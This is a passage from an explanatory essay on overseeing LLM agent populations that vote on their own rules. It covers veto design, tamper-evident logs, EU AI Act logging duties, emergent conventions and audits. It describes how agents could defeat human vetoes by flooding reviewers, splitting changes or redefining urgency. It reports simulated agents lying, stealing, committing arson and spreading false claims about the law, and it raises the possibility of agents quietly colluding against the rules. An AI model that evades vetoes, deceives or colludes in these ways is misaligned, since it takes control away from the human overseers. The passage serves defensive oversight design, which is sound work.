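The veto should be among the rules that agents cannot amend. Otherwise, as explained earlier, they could repeal it first and then pass the changes it would have blocked. Protecting the text of the veto is relatively easy, but agents can also defeat the veto without changing its wording.

Agents could change what counts as "urgent" if urgent changes skip the delay. They could alter the list of people who receive notice, or the program that sends it. They could also split a large change into ten small ones that each fall below the level that needs a signature. Arbitrum's flaw in May was similar, since an attacker could have left every voting rule intact and stopped the results from being transmitted. The definitions, the delay timer, the list of reviewers and the channel used to notify them all need the same protection as the veto.

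Flooding is the cheapest attack. If a thousand agents each submit one proposal on a Monday, that makes 250 hours of reading. One reviewer gets through 120 proposals in a working week, and under a seven-day veto the other 880 become rules. No agent has to intend this. The fix is to limit the number of proposals whose clocks are running to what the reviewers can read:

*proposals with running clocks* ≤ *review hours in the veto period* ÷ *hours per review*

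The limit here is 30 ÷ 0.25, or 120 proposals. The rest wait with their clocks stopped. The agents can vote on which proposals go first, but the operator has to set the limit and should lower it whenever a reviewer is on holiday.

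## Records of rule changes, and changes no record shows

A manager who wants to undo an amendment needs to know what changed and how. Suppose a warehouse agent cancels another firm's booking on Thursday and cites a penalty that the agents raised on Wednesday. To judge the cancellation, the manager has to find out whether the vote was valid, when the new penalty took effect, and which version the agent had in its prompt.

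| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact old and new wording | The rule in force can differ from the one that passed |
| Proposer and its principal | One firm can hide behind several agents |
| Electoral roll at the time of the vote | Nobody can recompute the majority |
| Each vote, with the voter's reason | Blocs and careless voting go unnoticed |
| Everything the voters saw | A slanted summary leaves no trace |
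| Test results, including failed attempts | The proposer can keep only the best run |
| Human approvals, vetoes and silences | A missed deadline looks like consent |
| Time the rule took effect | Reviewers judge actions by the wrong rule |
| Rule version behind each later action | Breaking a rule looks the same as obeying an old one |

Each entry in the log of everyday actions should include a digital fingerprint of the rules in the agent's prompt at the time, because an agent may be acting on an outdated version. This is easy to leave out because it belongs in the action log rather than the record of rule changes. The Claude town in *Emergence World* adopted 32 articles in 15 days. At that rate, an agent that last loaded the constitution on Monday morning would be about four articles behind by Wednesday morning.

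A record of everything the voters saw has to include the layout of the prompt. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models on standard economic games. In one game, swapping the order of two actions in the prompt lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the wording and the payoffs stayed the same. A similar change to a ballot might swing a vote, and a record of the proposal's text alone would not show it.

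An agent's stated reason for a vote is better evidence of what it noticed than of why it voted that way. Publishing each vote lets a vote buyer check that the seller voted as agreed. The operator can avoid this by showing the agents only the totals and giving the individual votes to an auditor.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Whoever keeps the record could also rewrite it. Tamper-evident logs guard against this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte code. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

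*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, links the entries of its log in a hash chain:

*code of entry n* = SHA-256(*code of entry n* − 1, *n*, *contents of entry n*)

If somebody alters entry 40, its code changes, and so do the codes of entry 41 and every entry after it. A program that recomputes the chain will find the break at entry 40. But somebody who controls the whole log can also recompute all the later codes, and the program will then find no break. The operator should therefore regularly give the latest code to outsiders. If each warehouse manager receives it every evening, a forged history won't match the codes the managers already hold.

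Checking one old entry against the latest code means working through every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining the codes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single root code covers the whole log. To check entry 3 in a log of eight, a reviewer needs only three other codes, which cover entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The reviewer combines them with the code of entry 3 and compares the result with the root.

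Doubling the log adds one code to this *inclusion proof*. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 codes, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes, while a chain of a million codes takes up 32 megabytes.

*Right to History* (2026) points out that Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, already covers billions of entries in this way. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If firms also compare their root codes, an operator can't show them different histories.

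The operator sometimes has to delete information from records, for example when a driver asks the warehouse to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* allows this by chaining codes computed from the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content without breaking the chain. The operator should never need to erase the text of the rules.

### What an intact log can't prove

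A hash chain reveals later changes to a log entry, but an entry that was false from the start still gets a valid hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the same software that ran the agent. The hash chain flagged none of them, whereas a separate log outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals because its recorder can protect only the events that reach it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people still have to trust an operator who runs a separate log.

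A breach is easier to prove than good behaviour, because one genuine entry can prove that an agent took a loading bay it had no right to. To prove that it never did, an auditor needs records that would have included every such case, such as readings from the bay gates.

Votes are easier to record completely, because the electoral roll shows how many entries to expect. Each ballot in the warehouse should produce twelve entries, one for each agent, whether it voted, abstained or failed to answer. If each firm also keeps signed receipts for its agents' votes, the operator can't secretly change a yes to a no. There is no way to know how many proposals to expect, so an independent party should number them as they arrive, so that a deletion leaves a gap in the sequence.

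A log can show that a program put a proposal's text into an agent's prompt, or that a manager had the page open for four seconds, but it can't prove that anyone read the proposal. Planting harmful proposals to see whether reviewers object is a better test of attention.

### One authoritative text

In *Emergence World*, agents' statements about the law sometimes contradicted the database. Flora, an agent in the mixed town, announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE", although the town had rejected it. Another agent claimed that a proposal had passed when it had been rejected 37 hours earlier, in a vote the agent had taken part in. Akkil and colleagues found these errors by comparing the agents' messages with the voting records. The agents had tools for reading the constitution and listing proposals, so they could have checked too, but they were not required to.

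The official record itself contained a third error, which a hash chain would have preserved. The record listed the proposal to create Lux as "implemented", but the new agent never arrived, though the mixed town's survivors waited for it. The town did gain a working software tool named after Lux, which agents used three times.

If agents can learn the rules from one another's messages, a false announcement can have the same effect as an amendment. An agent that believed Flora would have started following a rule that had been voted down, while its neighbours followed the old rules. The population therefore needs one authoritative text of the rules, with a version number, that a program loads into every agent's prompt at the start of each turn. Only the program that counts the votes, or a human with the power to overrule it, should be able to change that text.

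These towns showed that making the text available isn't enough. When a message cites an article or a proposal, the delivery software should attach that item's current status. Flora's neighbours would then have seen "rejected" beside the announcement. This won't catch vaguer claims, such as "we all agreed to this last week". The register should also record "passed", "in force" and "carried out" as separate statuses, and mark a new agent as created only after a program has found it on the roster.

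### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. Some amendments would qualify, and a provider can't reliably identify those without logging every amendment.

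Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* advises providers to decide what to log based on the system's risks and purpose. Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, ballots or electoral rolls. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, which come from confusion over who does what and who checks it. A record of amendments would capture some of what those logs miss.

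The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is too short for records of amendments, because a rule adopted in January may cause a dispute in December. Operators should keep the record of an amendment while the rule is in force, and afterwards until nobody can bring a claim under it.

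A European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 enacted the postponement that the Commission had proposed in 2025. Article 12, like the human oversight duties in Article 14, now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An amendment might therefore end an older agent population's exemption, but it is unclear whether a rule that agents vote through would count as a design change.

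### Change without amendment

Even the best amendment record contains only the changes that went through the procedure. The rules agents follow can also change through reinterpretation, disuse, private memory and convention, while the text stays the same.

Reinterpretation gives old words a new meaning. Suppose a rule lets an agent hold a bay for a "reasonable" time, and the operator replaces a model that interprets this as 10 minutes with one that interprets it as 20. Every agent then changes its behaviour on the same day. Courts also reinterpret constitutions, but usually case by case and with published reasons.

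A rule can stay in the written text after people stop applying it. Canada's constitution still allows the federal government to strike down provincial laws, but the government last did so in 1943. In the GPT-5-mini town, the constitutional duty to vote also fell into disuse.

Private memory can give each agent a slightly different constitution. In *Emergence World*, agents could save beliefs to a section of their own prompt called "Your Soul", which Akkil and colleagues describe as holding core truths that override all other context. Agents needed no approval to add a belief, so an agent could put its own rule above every article the town had passed.

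A convention is a pattern that members follow because they expect the others to follow it. After George Washington declined to seek a third term, no American president won one for well over a century, although nothing in the Constitution prevented it. Franklin Roosevelt, a popular president, broke the convention by winning a third term in 1940, and an amendment ratified in 1951 made the two-term limit a written rule.

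Rules that grow out of practice can still become rigid. Wikipedia's editors treat many of their written policies as descriptions of what the community already does. Heaberlin and DeDeo, in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2016), studied 15 years of these pages and found that norms written by the earliest users persisted and dominated the rest. Halfaker and colleagues, in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), found that the written norms had become harder to change, especially for newer editors. Agents' early habits may last in the same way, which is another reason to review a new population most closely at the start.

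Wikipedia also has public discussion pages where editors can argue about a custom before anyone writes it down. But agents can settle on a convention without any of them knowing the group has one.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). In each interaction, a program paired two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five interactions, but their prompts never mentioned the larger group.

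Every population settled on a single letter, most within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference between the letters on their first move.

A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how a group can acquire a preference that its members lack. With no history, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time, so M became more common as failures accumulated.

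An operator who tested each agent alone would have found nothing unusual. Baronchelli draws the political conclusion from such results that people may authorise every deal their agents make without authorising the standard terms that emerge from the deals collectively.

Group size also affects which choice a population settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how four models chose between two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where none existed. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That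 size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with ten agents may not predict what a thousand will do.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a pattern that comes out the same way every time isn't really a norm, because the group could not have settled on anything else under those conditions. An operator can't remove such a pattern by wiping the agents' memories, because the agents will probably settle on it again.

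### How few agents can change a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the rival letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

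Bin Tareaf repeated the test on newer and mostly smaller models. Ten of the twelve formed conventions. In seven of these, a committed minority of 20% to 40% could overturn the convention, and in two others even 40% wasn't enough. The study is also relevant to a dispute about whether the models are negotiating or merely reproducing famous experiments from their training data. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Some of the earlier agreement must therefore have come from the shared order of the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

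In these studies any agent could meet any other, but working agents mostly deal with a few partners. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few had many links. The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on their positions in the network. The first column of figures below gives the median number needed, and the other columns are derived from the number of links in the network.

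| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Average links per agent | Share of places in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 2.6% | 54 | 16% |
| Random | 16% | 8.6 | 16% |
| Least connected | 35% | 4.1 | 17% |

The last column suggests that a convention gives way when committed agents fill about a sixth of the places in conversations, however many agents that takes. This estimate is rough because results varied widely around the medians, and in some cases nearly every agent had to be committed. But it suggests that operators should watch each principal's share of the messages as well as its share of the votes. An agent that coordinates the others deserves the most attention.

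If the warehouse agents behaved similarly, two of the twelve might be able to change a custom, whereas changing a written rule takes seven votes. But the agents in these games had no reason to care which word the group adopted. A firm that benefits from a custom would presumably defend it, and nobody has run the experiment with conventions that favour some agents over others.

### Behaviour in mixed company

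*Emergence World* provides some evidence on conduct that matters more than choosing a letter. The table gives the share of each model's actions that involved violence, theft or arson.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift* and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the other agents around it. The fall for Grok is striking, but the comparison is flawed because Grok did not fill the same roles in both towns. The Grok town's figure covers all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" instructed to provoke conflict, while Grok had only three roles in the mixed town, none of them the mediator. The towns' written laws also differed, since the mixed town had passed 15 new articles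 and the Grok town had passed none.

The Claude figure comes from one agent, Kade, which had the same role in both towns. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed one. An agent with a constant rate of 3 in 4,122 would commit none in 1,826 actions about 26% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence of a change. The circumstances are stronger evidence. After Flora had twice burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. That looks more like retaliation than the gradual adoption of a neighbour's standards, but it does mean that an agent that commits no violations among its own copies may commit them elsewhere.

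### Auditing behaviour against the text

To find unrecorded rule changes, an auditor has to compare what the agents do with what the rules require. For each rule, the auditor counts how often it applied and how often the agents followed it. Suppose warehouse agents overstayed 200 times in both June and September, but received 180 penalties in June and 40 in September. An auditor who looked only at the penalties might find all 40 September penalties correct and miss that most overstays now went unpenalized.

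A controlled test on a copy of the system can help to find the cause. The auditor gives the same set of overstays to the current agents and to fresh copies without memories, with and without the rule in their prompts. The results might be:

| Agents | Rule in the prompt | Rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents | 20% penalised | 20% penalised |
| Fresh copies | 90% penalised | 5% penalised |

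Here the text still works on fresh copies, so the current agents must have learned to ignore it. If fresh copies with the rule also penalised only 20%, the likely cause would be a new model that interprets the wording differently. To tell private memory from convention, the auditor could place one current agent among fresh copies. If it starts imposing penalties again, it had probably been following the other current agents. The auditor needs to test the fresh copies before they have interacted for long, because they may develop the same convention.

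Some rules take judgement to apply, and a language model can search the log for possible breaches. When Akkil and colleagues did this with 70,489 actions, they found two kinds of counting error as well as false alarms. One lie told to five agents counted as five violations, so the 29 flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. When a batch of 50 actions failed to process, the program recorded all 50 as not violations. An audit should report such actions as unchecked.

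People should also check a random sample of the actions that the model did not flag. If they examine 300 and find no breaches, the true rate is probably below 1%. In a log of about 70,000 actions, 1% would still be about 700 breaches, so serious offences need a direct check, such as comparing every claimed payment with the ledger.

When practice differs from a written rule, the managers can enforce the rule, or the agents can propose an amendment that matches what they now do. The right choice depends on why the practice changed. If the agents stopped imposing penalties because roadworks were delaying every lorry, a longer time limit would be sensible. If two firms' agents had quietly agreed to overlook each other's overstays, writing that practice into the rules would give them an advantage they never had to win a vote for.
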